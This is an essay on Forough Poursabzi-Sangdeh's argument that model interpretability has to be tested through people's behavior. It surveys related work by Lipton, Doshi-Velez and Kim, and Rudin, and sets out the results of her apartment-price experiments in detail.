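# Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh on testing interpretability with human-subject experiments

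## What "interpretable" meant before the experiments

In machine learning, interpretability is how well people can understand and use a predictive model. Demand for it grew as such models began to inform decisions about loans, bail, hiring and medical treatment. Researchers mostly judged it by looking at the model, and counted a short formula as interpretable but not a large neural network. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, a computer scientist at Microsoft, is one of those who think this is the wrong way to judge it. With Daniel Goldstein, Jake Hofman, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, she wrote *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports experiments in which people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. They published the final version in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

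Poursabzi-Sangdeh received her doctorate from the University of Colorado Boulder in 2018 with a dissertation titled *Design and Empirical Evaluation of Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning*. She had interned under Vaughan at Microsoft Research in New York in the summer of 2017, and she returned there as a postdoctoral researcher from 2018 to 2020. She then moved to responsible-AI work at Microsoft. The company's profile *Forough Poursabzi* lists her recent subject as the psychological risks of AI, including chatbots and AI companions.

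### Features, coefficients and black boxes

Take an apartment on the Upper West Side of New York with one bathroom and 925 square feet of floor. One of the models in the apartment study uses only these two inputs, which machine-learning researchers call features. It multiplies the number of bathrooms by $350,000 and the floor area by $1,000, adds the two products, and subtracts a fixed $260,000:

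350,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 925 − 260,000 = 1,015,000

The apartment in fact sold for $925,000, so the model overshot by $90,000.

The multipliers are the model's coefficients. Each one is the amount the prediction changes when its feature rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. They come from linear regression, which takes past cases with known outcomes (here, apartments sold between 2013 and 2015) and finds the coefficients that bring the predictions closest to those outcomes, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The researchers then rounded the coefficients to make them easy to read. Learning from cases with known outcomes is called supervised learning, and nearly all of the early argument about interpretability concerned models trained this way.

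Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call a model clear when the people using it can see its internals, in this case the coefficients, and a black box when they see only the inputs and the prediction. The same linear regression can be either, depending on what is displayed. Anyone who sees its formula can redo the calculation. Elsewhere, "black box" more often means a deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of calculation. An engineer can print out all of the network's parameters and still have no idea why it made a given prediction.

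Researchers usually got an "interpretable" model in one of two ways. One was to build a simple model from the start. Poursabzi-Sangdeh gives the example of point systems, in which the user adds, subtracts and multiplies a few small numbers to get the prediction. Additive models are somewhat richer. Their prediction is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature or a pair of features, so a reader can plot and examine each term on its own.

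The other way was to leave a complex model as it was and explain it afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin proposed a much-cited method for explaining a single prediction. It fits a small linear model that imitates the complex one on similar cases, and the linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. Other methods score how much each feature contributed to a prediction, or estimate which training examples influenced it most. Either way, researchers could call the result interpretable without checking whether any user understood more than before.

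### Lipton on a word with several meanings

Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, criticized this habit in a workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He wrote that many papers called their models interpretable without argument, and that few defined the word or explained why the property mattered. Unless everyone already agreed on an unwritten definition, he argued, these claims had a "quasi-scientific character". He reviewed the literature and concluded that no shared definition existed.

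He began with the reasons people want interpretability. A standard accuracy score needs only the model's predictions and the true answers, so people who also ask for an interpretation must care about something the score leaves out. Some authors wanted interpretability for trust, and others hoped to find clues to causes in the data. Some wanted to know whether a model would work outside the conditions in which it had learned, and others wanted to give a human decision-maker more information than a prediction alone. Still others wanted to check automated decisions for discrimination.

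Lipton illustrated the worry about changed conditions with a well-known example from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have taken that treatment away from them, and testing the model's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed the problem.

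Trust was the most popular motive for interpretability, but the word had several meanings. If it means confidence that a model performs well, then a sufficiently accurate model already justifies it, and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with the model, people may gain it from an understanding that serves no practical purpose. Lipton also considered trust as a willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by deferring to a model that errs only where they err too, but a model that fails on cases people find easy may always need supervision.

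Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else one can learn from the model. He divided transparency into three kinds.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The two-feature apartment model easily meets this standard, but a linear model with thousands of features does not, and neither does a very deep decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions about the features that ends in a prediction. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thought human capacity was so limited that the exact threshold hardly mattered. He concluded that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a large enough version of any of them could be less transparent than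 a compact neural network.

Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation in a model should have an intuitive reading. The figure of $350,000 per bathroom seems to have one. Lipton warned that such readings are fragile, because a coefficient depends on which other features are in the model. For example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the features also cover old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because people at high risk are also more likely to get the vaccine. Similarly, in an eight-feature version of the apartment study's model, the total number of rooms had a negative weight, which corrected for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conceded that people might have taken it for a mistake.

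Lipton used "algorithmic transparency" to mean understanding the training procedure. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data. Deep learning had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. He added that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

Linear models are commonly believed to be more interpretable than deep networks, but whether they are depends on which meaning of the word is used. Linear models have greater algorithmic transparency. In the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton argued that they are often less interpretable in other senses, because a linear model tends to need heavily engineered features to match a deep network's accuracy, and its coefficients then apply to quantities with no plain meaning. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, which a person can at least recognize.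 In his own research on medical records, linear models approached the performance of neural networks only by losing decomposability. This one case does not establish how common the trade-off is, but it refutes the claim that linear models are always easier to interpret.

If people are interpretable at all, it is through post-hoc explanation. They give reasons for their decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be different from the one that produced the decisions. Lipton saw the appeal of post-hoc explanation for machines, since it doesn't require sacrificing accuracy, but he also saw how it could mislead. In one system he discussed, a separate model learned to produce verbal explanations by imitating human players' explanations, so its output could sound plausible without describing what the system had actually done. He compared this to admissions, where talk of leadership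 or originality has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

Lipton argued that anyone who claims interpretability should first settle on a definition. His standards of evidence were less even. He wanted post-hoc methods to have a clear objective and a demonstration that they achieve it, but he thought a form of transparency could be shown directly. This seems right for algorithmic transparency, which is a matter of proof. Simulatability is harder to establish that way. Whether a person can work through a model in reasonable time depends on the person as well as the model, and Lipton's essay contains no experiments on people.

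### Doshi-Velez and Kim on how to test it

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". By this definition, the same model could be interpretable to a statistician but not to a nurse. They observed that researchers at the time either showed that a system was useful in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable and then looked for the best model within it. Both practices relied on a feeling of "you'll know it when you see it". That feeling may be sound, but researchers cannot use it to determine whether all the models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable, or how a model with few features compares with one based on typical examples.

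Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that many systems do not need to be interpretable. A machine that sorts mail by postal code needs no explanation because its mistakes have no serious consequences. Mistakes in aircraft collision avoidance are serious, but people trust those systems without explanations because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the solutions in practice. Interpretability is needed when the designers could not write down everything that matters. A clinical system may optimize cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. A lender may want a fair model but be unable to put fairness fully into a formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished this incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they cannot do the same for a consideration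 that was left out of the problem. Explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible. This account is close to Lipton's mismatch between formal and real objectives, but it also identifies when interpretability is unnecessary.

Their most influential proposal was a scheme of three levels at which one can test a claim of interpretability.

The most demanding is application-grounded evaluation, which involves real users and real tasks. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the researcher measures whether they do better, for instance by catching more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted the results compared with how much explanations written by people help others with the same task. These tests give the strongest evidence but cost the most, since experts are expensive and have little time.

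Human-grounded evaluation still uses human subjects but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. In one design, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In another, they also see the output and say what would have to change in the input to produce a different one. The apartment experiments are human-grounded. An older example involves topic models, programs that sort a collection of documents into themes and represent each theme by a list of words. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and colleagues tested these models by adding a word that didn't belong to a list and asking people to find it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, who worked on topic models for much of her doctorate, illustrates the test with the words metropolitan, carrier, rail, agriculture, freight and passenger. Someone who picks out "agriculture" has understood that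 the theme is transportation.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. The researcher chooses a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of features in a model, and shows that a new method scores better on it. This costs little and requires no approval from an ethics board. But Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such a test most appropriate once someone has already validated the stand-in, for example in human-grounded experiments. An algorithm that produces models with fewer features therefore counts as progress in interpretability only if people have been shown to understand such models better. They made exceptions for methods that are not yet mature and for cases in which experiments on people would be unethical. The first exception is wide, since almost any new method could qualify as immature.

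They left open which stand-ins suit which applications. One idea was a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns. Each cell would record how well people performed a task with a method's help, and statistical analysis could then identify the underlying factors that make a method suitable for a task. Filling in the table would take a lot of work, because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application.

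In her 2018 dissertation, Poursabzi-Sangdeh cited both papers for the point that researchers still had no agreed way to define or measure interpretability. The call for human evaluation has had a modest effect on practice since then. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the collection, reported some form of human study. The percentage probably overstates the neglect, because a search by terms can miss studies that use other words, some papers may make no claim about users, and others may rely on a proxy measure that earlier experiments had validated, which Doshi-Velez and Kim would accept. But with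 so few human studies in the collection, there cannot be many validated proxies.

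## The argument that behavior decides what is interpretable

Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to back claims of interpretability with experiments on people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues went further in the CHI version of their paper, writing that what is interpretable "must be defined by people's behavior, not by what appeals to intuition". Their argument has four steps.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her coauthors begin with a confusion Lipton had described, that "interpretability" can mean simplicity, transparency, simulatability or trustworthiness. People also want different things from a model. A regulator may want to know why a lender turned down an applicant, while a data scientist wants to find a bug and a chief executive has to make a high-stakes decision. An approach that suits the regulator may not help the data scientist or the executive.

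Designers can change interpretability only indirectly, through factors such as the number of features, the complexity of the model, whether users see its internals, and the user interface. In her dissertation, Poursabzi-Sangdeh called such factors properties of the model in one chapter and properties of the system design in a later one. The later wording is better, because an interface is not part of a model. If a new screen layout can make the same linear regression easier to use, then interpretability depends on how someone presents the model and who is looking at it, as well as on the model itself.

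On this view, interpretability depends on what people can do with a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested three abilities that researchers often associate with interpretability: guessing what the model will predict, following its predictions when that helps, and catching its mistakes. They counted a mistake as caught if a participant gave a better price than the model, whether or not she knew why the model had made it. The dissertation had also treated closeness to the model's prediction as a measure of trust. The CHI paper describes it only as following the prediction, which is safer because people may follow a model when they doubt their own judgment.

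Finally, the same factor can affect these abilities differently. A list of coefficients may help someone work out a prediction but distract them from an unusual apartment. In the apartment experiments, people were best at guessing the predictions of a small, clear model, but visible coefficients often made them worse at correcting a model's large mistakes.

The five authors conclude from this that interpretability is "a latent—and fundamentally human—property", one that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can measure. To study it, researchers change one factor at a time and record what people do. The last step of the argument matters most in practice. If success at one task does not carry over to another, a designer who wants users to catch mistakes has to test whether they do. A reader can accept this and still reject the rest of the argument.

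### The talks, the podcast and a door with a camera

The claim grew firmer over time. In the dissertation, what counts as interpretable "is defined by people, not algorithms". In a later draft of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wrote that user behavior "should" define it, and they changed "should" to "must" in the CHI version.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh put the case more simply in her talks. For MLconf in San Francisco in November 2018, she said that nobody can understand interpretability without running experiments on people, and that good accuracy on test data seldom convinces users that a model is reliable outside the laboratory. At O'Reilly's AI conference in New York in April 2019, she made the same argument to practitioners, contrasting the behavior of end users with the intuitions of modelers.

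She also discussed the subject on O'Reilly's data podcast. In *It's time for data scientists to collaborate with researchers in other disciplines*, the host, Lorica (2019), lists the lack of standard metrics among the topics they discussed and reports her view that data scientists should work closely with other disciplines because so many applications assist people. Nathan quotes her in *Themes and conferences per pacoid episode 9* as saying that questions about trust and auditability are "impossible to answer" without thinking about the human in the loop.

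"Human in the loop" means that a person takes part in a decision that a machine could make alone. Companies often recommend this as a safeguard for facial recognition. In *A Human in the Loop is Not Enough*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Samadi and colleagues (2020) asked for evidence to support this recommendation, as they would for a claim that a model is interpretable. In their example, a camera system at a building's entrance compares each visitor's picture with pictures of people allowed to enter, and opens the door if the similarity passes a threshold. Otherwise, a guard decides. The guard could make the system fairer, but could also make it less fair, because people recognize faces of their own race better than faces of other races. The researchers saw little empirical evidence either way.

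Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, later found that people matched faces better with the help of a simulated recognition system, but not as well as the system did alone. Even when the system failed only on pairs that people find easy, participants often didn't correct its errors, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. Because these results concern accuracy, they don't settle whether having a guard supervise face recognition at a door makes entry fairer, but they do show that the benefits of supervision need to be tested.

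### Inferred from behavior, or defined by it

The conclusion of the CHI paper treats interpretability both as a latent property and as a property defined by behavior, and these two ideas do not fit together well. Researchers infer a latent property from behavior and can infer it wrongly, which would be impossible if behavior defined the property.

Hanna Wallach, one of the five authors, had worked on this distinction. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), she and Abigail Jacobs brought the theory of measurement from the social sciences into debates about algorithms. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe, such as socioeconomic status. To measure it, a researcher has to decide what it means in practice and then use a statistical model to link it to data such as income. Each of these choices rests on assumptions, and the resulting measure may not match the construct. *Measurement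 as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who uses past salary to measure the quality of employees, which builds existing gender and racial pay gaps into the score. This criticism makes sense only if quality is something other than salary. If the employer had defined quality as past salary, the score would be correct by definition.

Likewise, if interpretability just is a certain pattern of behavior, no experiment that records the pattern can measure it badly. Yet Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from their data whether participants understood why the model went wrong, and they recommend interviews and think-aloud studies to find out. They evidently think understanding involves more than the prices participants entered.

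A reasonable reply is that the full sentence contrasts behavior with intuition, so it can be read as a claim about evidence. On this reading, when people disagree about whether a model is interpretable, what its users manage to do should count for more than how simple it looks to its designer. The argument then holds, although "defined" was too strong a word.

The weaker reading requires researchers to check how good the behavioral evidence is. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that act as judges, lists several tests for a measure, including whether it covers every relevant aspect of the construct, whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and whether it partly captures something else. In the apartment study, for instance, arithmetic skill might explain some of participants' success at guessing a clear model's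 predictions. Agreement between measures is harder to establish because, according to the argument, one factor may raise one outcome and lower another. If that happened regularly, the results might reflect several properties rather than a single one called interpretability.

### Explanations that are useful and false

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg raised a different problem in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about models that process language. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. People can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, because someone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

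Measuring users' performance instead of their opinions doesn't establish whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case to show this. A program highlights the words that supposedly led a model to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to accept answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the rest, so they make better decisions. The program would therefore score well on a test of users' decisions, even though its highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

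The apartment experiments avoid the difficulty because their clear models display the actual coefficients. For post-hoc explanations, a wider choice of tasks would help. Researchers could remove the highlights and ask users to predict the model's answers to new texts, and a user who believed that the random words mattered would probably do badly. Still, a false explanation can match the model on every case in an experiment and fail on the next one. Data about users can therefore show whether they are able to use an explanation, but checking whether it is true requires comparing it with the model directly.

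### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks a model's form matters in itself when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box on every input, it would be the same model, and the black box would be unnecessary. A judge or doctor who has only the explanation cannot know which cases it gets wrong. Rudin also denied that simple models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. One of her examples, a short list of rules about age and criminal history, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts.

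Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite evidence that simple models match complex ones in some domains, and Nathan reports the same observation from the podcast, that modelers who invest enough time can often find a fairly simple model. The two sides disagree about what a simple form guarantees. It guarantees that the user sees the real model, but Rudin's argument about faithfulness doesn't settle whether the user then makes better decisions.

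The CHI paper also lists uses of transparency that its experiments did not test. Policy makers may insist on seeing a model that informs sentencing, to be sure that it doesn't rely on race or a proxy for race. Access to a model's internals also makes some kinds of debugging possible. As experts, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her coauthors could see from the coefficients that their models put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and they used this flaw to construct some of the unusual apartments. Participants who were shown the same formula often failed to correct for it.

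Debugging fits easily into the behavioral argument, since it is another task for another kind of user and researchers can run experiments on it. Legal scrutiny fits less well. An auditor can check whether race is among the inputs by looking at the formula, and the answer doesn't depend on how auditors behave in an experiment. (Finding proxies is harder because it also takes data.) Rudin seems to be right that some reasons for wanting a simple form have nothing to do with how well people perform with it.

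Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, doubts that form is needed for trust. He argues that people can trust a model without seeing inside it if they can choose inputs and observe what it does with them. He notes that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen is interested in the model's behavior, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues study the user's. But he too allows that interpretability can help with debugging and legal compliance, and that it can reduce the amount of data needed to judge a model.

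### Which behavior counts

Researchers who accept behavior as the standard must still choose which behavior to record, and that choice can change their conclusion. Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020). They ran two online experiments and an in-person think-aloud study, using decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Some participants predicted what the AI would decide, given its explanation, while others made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Results from the prediction task did not carry over to the decision task, and participants' ratings of trust and preference did not indicate how well they performed.

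This counts against simulation as a general test of interpretability, since guessing a model's output is the kind of proxy task that proved misleading. It also supports the premise that outcomes can diverge. The objection applies only partly to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, because they also asked participants for their own price estimates and used those to judge how closely people followed the model. But the participants were estimating prices online for a flat fee, and someone buying an apartment might look more closely at a third bathroom. The appeal to behavior leaves open how close to real use an experiment has to come, so researchers have to decide that from the model's purpose before they can call any result a success.

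### When the participants are programs

Experiments on people are also expensive, and they can fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe the obstacles to running them in facial recognition. Existing face datasets tend to show celebrities or politicians, in pictures that look little like those taken at a badly lit entrance. Students and online workers stand in for trained guards, but don't have their own jobs or safety at risk. Even minor changes to the interface altered participants' behavior.

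According to Georgia Tech, where Samira Samadi was a student, she ran one such study with 300 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. She expected them to treat lighter-skinned and darker-skinned faces differently, but the results didn't match her expectation. The researchers couldn't tell whether the participants were biased or had misunderstood the task, so they decided not to publish.

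Using a program in place of human participants costs less. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a machine-learning model on the same information a human subject would see, including the explanation, and measured how often it gave the right answer on new cases. They tested this on three tasks: predicting a model's output, saying whether the output would rise if one feature increased, and detecting faulty training data. Where one explanation helped the program far more than another, it also helped people more.

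Chen and colleagues explicitly meant the method to screen explanations before a human study, not to replace one. Their program has no cognitive biases, for example. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the clear model in the apartment experiments made people do worse by giving them too much to look at. A program that can process every coefficient and feature at once would probably not have shown this effect.

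Researchers have since used language models for more ambitious automation. Much research on neural networks now uses sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into many separate patterns. One language model describes the kind of text that activates a pattern, and another uses the description to predict where the pattern will be active in new text. The pattern's interpretability score measures how closely these predictions match its actual activity. This method, called simulation, resembles the guessing task in the apartment study, with a language model taking the place of the human participant.

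van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether such scores are stable. They took networks with 160 million and 8 billion parameters and varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording. They then compared the effect of these choices with the effect of changing the autoencoder, which is what researchers often use the scores to compare. The choices mattered more on all four kinds of score they examined. For simulation on the smaller network, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the autoencoder for less than 7%.

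They also calculated how much of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between patterns, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.5 is poor. Simulation reached 0.86 for the smaller network and 0.93 for the larger when they reworded the descriptions, but fell to about zero for both when they drew new examples. The ten highest-scoring patterns on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another no more than chance would predict. The averages didn't show this problem because they stayed fairly steady while individual patterns changed places. Some sensitivity to the choice of texts is legitimate, since a pattern may respond only to computer code, for example. But the scores also differed between two general collections of web text, where that explanation is weak.

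These scores concern patterns inside a network, and explanations of single predictions may do better. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only reliability, which they consider necessary for any claim of validity. Even a perfectly stable score would measure how well one language model can use another's description. Finding out whether people can use it would still require an experiment with human subjects.

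## The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 people on Mechanical Turk for their four experiments. All were in the United States, and nobody could take part in more than one experiment. The researchers pre-registered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not fit them to the results afterwards.

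### One set of predictions, four displays

In the first experiment, four randomly assigned groups each saw a model with either two or eight features, shown either with its coefficients or as a black box. A fifth group estimated prices without a model.

The eight-feature model used the number of bathrooms and the floor area, plus bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. All participants saw all eight facts about each apartment, so those with the two-feature model had more information than the model used. This often happens in practice. For example, a doctor with a simple risk score for breast cancer can also look at the whole mammogram.

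Two models with different features normally make different predictions, and people might prefer one simply because it is more accurate. To remove this difference, the researchers first gave the eight-feature model the same fixed amount and the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area as the smaller model, and fitted only the other six coefficients. They then chose ordinary apartments for which both models predicted the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000, as participants saw it. Any difference between the groups on these apartments, beyond chance, therefore came from the display.

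Participants first practiced on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate, and learned the actual price. They then evaluated twelve new apartments without learning the prices. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the actual price. The first ten of these twelve were ordinary. The last two had too many bathrooms for their size, and they came last because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

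### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The stranger of the two had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet of floor. The two-feature model prices it like this:

350,000 × 3 + 1,000 × 726 − 260,000 = 1,516,000

Participants saw a prediction of $1.5 million. The prediction for the same apartment with one bathroom would be $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms account for almost half the predicted price, no matter how little room there is for them. The eight-feature model includes bedrooms but has no term for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and its prediction of $1,475,960 also rounds to $1.5 million.

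The researchers invented this apartment because they found no real one on which both models made the same large mistake. It has no selling price, so the claim that $1.5 million is too high relies on common sense. The other unusual apartment was real, and its selling price supports the researchers' judgment. It had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and sold for $649,000, while the models predicted about $1.2 million and $1.1 million.

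### The measures

Call the model's prediction m, a participant's guess at that prediction u_m, and the participant's own estimate of the selling price u_a. The main measures are then:

- simulation error: |m − u_m|
- deviation: |m − u_a|

A small deviation on ordinary apartments means the participant followed the model closely, while a large deviation on the unusual ones counts as catching the mistake. The researchers also measured how far each estimate was from the actual price.

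Deviation cannot distinguish a participant who changed her mind from one who already agreed with the model. For the third experiment, the researchers therefore added the weight of advice, which compares a first estimate u1 with a final estimate u2:

|u2 − u1| / |m − u1|

Suppose the model predicts $1,000,000. One participant starts at $800,000 and moves to $950,000, which gives a weight of advice of 150,000 / 200,000 = 0.75. Another starts at $950,000 and stays there, so her weight of advice is 0. Both end with a deviation of $50,000 from the model's prediction.

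### The first two experiments

The first three columns below are averages over the ten ordinary apartments in experiment 1.

| Display | Simulation error | Deviation | Error against actual price | Estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132k | $155k | $233k | $1.48M |
| Clear, eight features | $261k | $164k | $248k | $1.38M |
| Black box, two features | $206k | $144k | $232k | $1.36M |
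| Black box, eight features | $239k | $151k | $234k | $1.25M |

As the researchers had expected, people guessed the predictions of the clear two-feature model best. Their average error was still $132,000, which is large when the formula is on the screen and suggests that many participants didn't do the sum. The paper's appendix also tests whether the effect of showing coefficients depends on the number of features, and for simulation error it clearly does. Showing coefficients reduced the error by $74,000 with two features and increased it by $22,000 with eight.

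The second hypothesis was that people would follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the black box with eight features. The deviation was $155,000 for the clear model and $151,000 for the black box, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result does not prove that the two displays are equal, but a rough calculation from the published test statistic puts the true difference between about $8,000 in the clear model's favor and $16,000 against it. The data therefore rule out a difference as large as $50,000, which the researchers had planned the experiment to detect.

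This comparison changes both factors at once, so it is weak evidence about either one alone. The appendix analyzes them separately. On average across both model sizes, people followed the clear models slightly less closely than the black boxes. The difference, about $12,000, was statistically significant but only 1% of the average selling price.

Having a model reduced participants' average error in predicting apartment prices from $331,000 to between $232,000 and $248,000. They would have done better still by copying the predictions they were shown, which missed by about $165,000, going by the prices in the appendix.

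On the three-bathroom apartment, participants who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated $1.5 million prediction than those who could not. This surprised the researchers. They had not pre-registered a direction, but their intuition was that seeing the coefficients would help people spot the mistake. On the real two-bathroom apartment, participants with a model did better than the model but worse than people without one. Those who saw the coefficients made larger errors than those with a black box.

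New York prices are unusual, and people unfamiliar with them might rely on whatever number they see. For experiment 2, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American ones, and they now predicted that clear models would do harm. The results were much the same as in experiment 1. In the order of the table, simulation errors were $12,000, $26,000, $20,000 and $22,000, and estimates for the three-bathroom apartment were $146,000, $136,000, $132,000 and $122,000. But in experiment 1, people had expressed slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, though they did not follow it more closely. That difference in confidence was not significant in experiment 2.

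### Estimating before seeing the model

Participants in experiment 3 estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their first estimate and the model's prediction, and gave a final estimate. In a pilot, the researchers had tried a simpler procedure in which participants made both estimates for one apartment before moving to the next. It failed because people with the clear two-feature model began to make first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen. They had probably learned the model's coefficients from earlier apartments.

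The average weight of advice was 0.64 for both clear models, 0.55 for the two-feature black box and 0.60 for the eight-feature one. The pre-registered comparison, 0.64 against 0.60, was again not significant. But the effect of transparency across all four displays, reported in the appendix, was significant, and people followed the clear models more closely, the reverse of experiment 1. The paper's summary that there was no significant difference is accurate for the pre-registered comparison. Together, the two experiments suggest that showing coefficients can slightly raise or lower how closely people follow a model, depending on the procedure.

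A fifth group saw the eight-feature black box labeled "Human Expert". Its members followed the advice about as closely as people who thought it came from a model. In earlier research, Jennifer Logg found that people prefer advice from an algorithm when they know nothing about its quality. The researchers suspect that this preference fades as people gain experience with the advice.

Transparency no longer did any harm on the unusual apartments. Making an estimate first may have forced people to look at each apartment properly. But participants also no longer guessed the model's predictions, and they practiced without the model, on three apartments instead of ten. Experiment 3 alone cannot show which of these changes mattered.

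### Overload, anchoring and a warning

The researchers proposed two reasons for the harm in experiments 1 and 2. The first is information overload, by which they mean a limit on visual attention rather than memory. With so many numbers on the screen, people may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms. The second is anchoring, people's tendency to shift an estimate toward a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate while their guess at the model's prediction was still on the screen. People with the clear two-feature model guessed its prediction accurately, so for the odd apartment they were looking at a high number. People with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout, and guessed lower. In experiment 3, the number on the screen was instead the participant's own first estimate.

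In experiment 4, the researchers used only the two-feature model and dropped the guessing step, which removed that anchor. When an apartment had an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, they pointed it out to half of the participants in a red message and asked them to take it into account.

| Display | 726 sq ft, no message | 726 sq ft, message | 350 sq ft, no message | 350 sq ft, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
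| Clear | $1.43M | $1.27M | $1.03M | $0.89M |
| Black box | $1.32M | $1.27M | $0.92M | $0.84M |

Both apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Without the message, the clear model again led to worse estimates, so anchoring on one's own guess cannot fully explain this effect. With the message, estimates fell in both groups, and the clear and black-box groups no longer differed significantly for either apartment.

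Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the message made up for the overload. This conclusion calls for a test of the interaction, meaning whether the message helped people with the clear model more than people with the black box, because a significant gap in one condition and a nonsignificant gap in another do not establish that the gaps differ. The appendix has interaction tests for the two factors of the first three experiments but none for experiment 4. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the narrowing for the larger apartment, where the gap went from $110,000 to nothing. It could explain the narrowing for the smaller one, where the gap went from $110,000 to $50,000. They have published their data and code, so anyone can run the interaction test.

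The results also fit an explanation other than overload. Some participants may have noticed the third bathroom but accepted the high price because the visible coefficient of $350,000 per bathroom gave a reason for it. A message calling the apartment unusual would weaken that reason too. Nobody tracked where participants looked, so the data don't show which participants missed the bathrooms and which were persuaded by the formula.

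The eight-feature displays provide mixed evidence for overload. When the researchers looked back at experiments 1 and 2, they found that people with the clear eight-feature model, which put the most numbers on the screen, were worst at simulating the model, followed it least on ordinary apartments and made the least accurate estimates, as overload would predict. The loss of accuracy was small, at most about $16,000 in experiment 1. Yet on the three-bathroom apartment these participants did better than those with the clear two-feature model, by $100,000 in experiment 1 and by $10,000 at the reduced prices of experiment 2. If more numbers hide more, they should have done worse. Anchoring explains this result more easily, since the eight-feature model was much harder to guess. Experiment 4 cannot show how much overload adds with eight features, because it included only the two-feature model.

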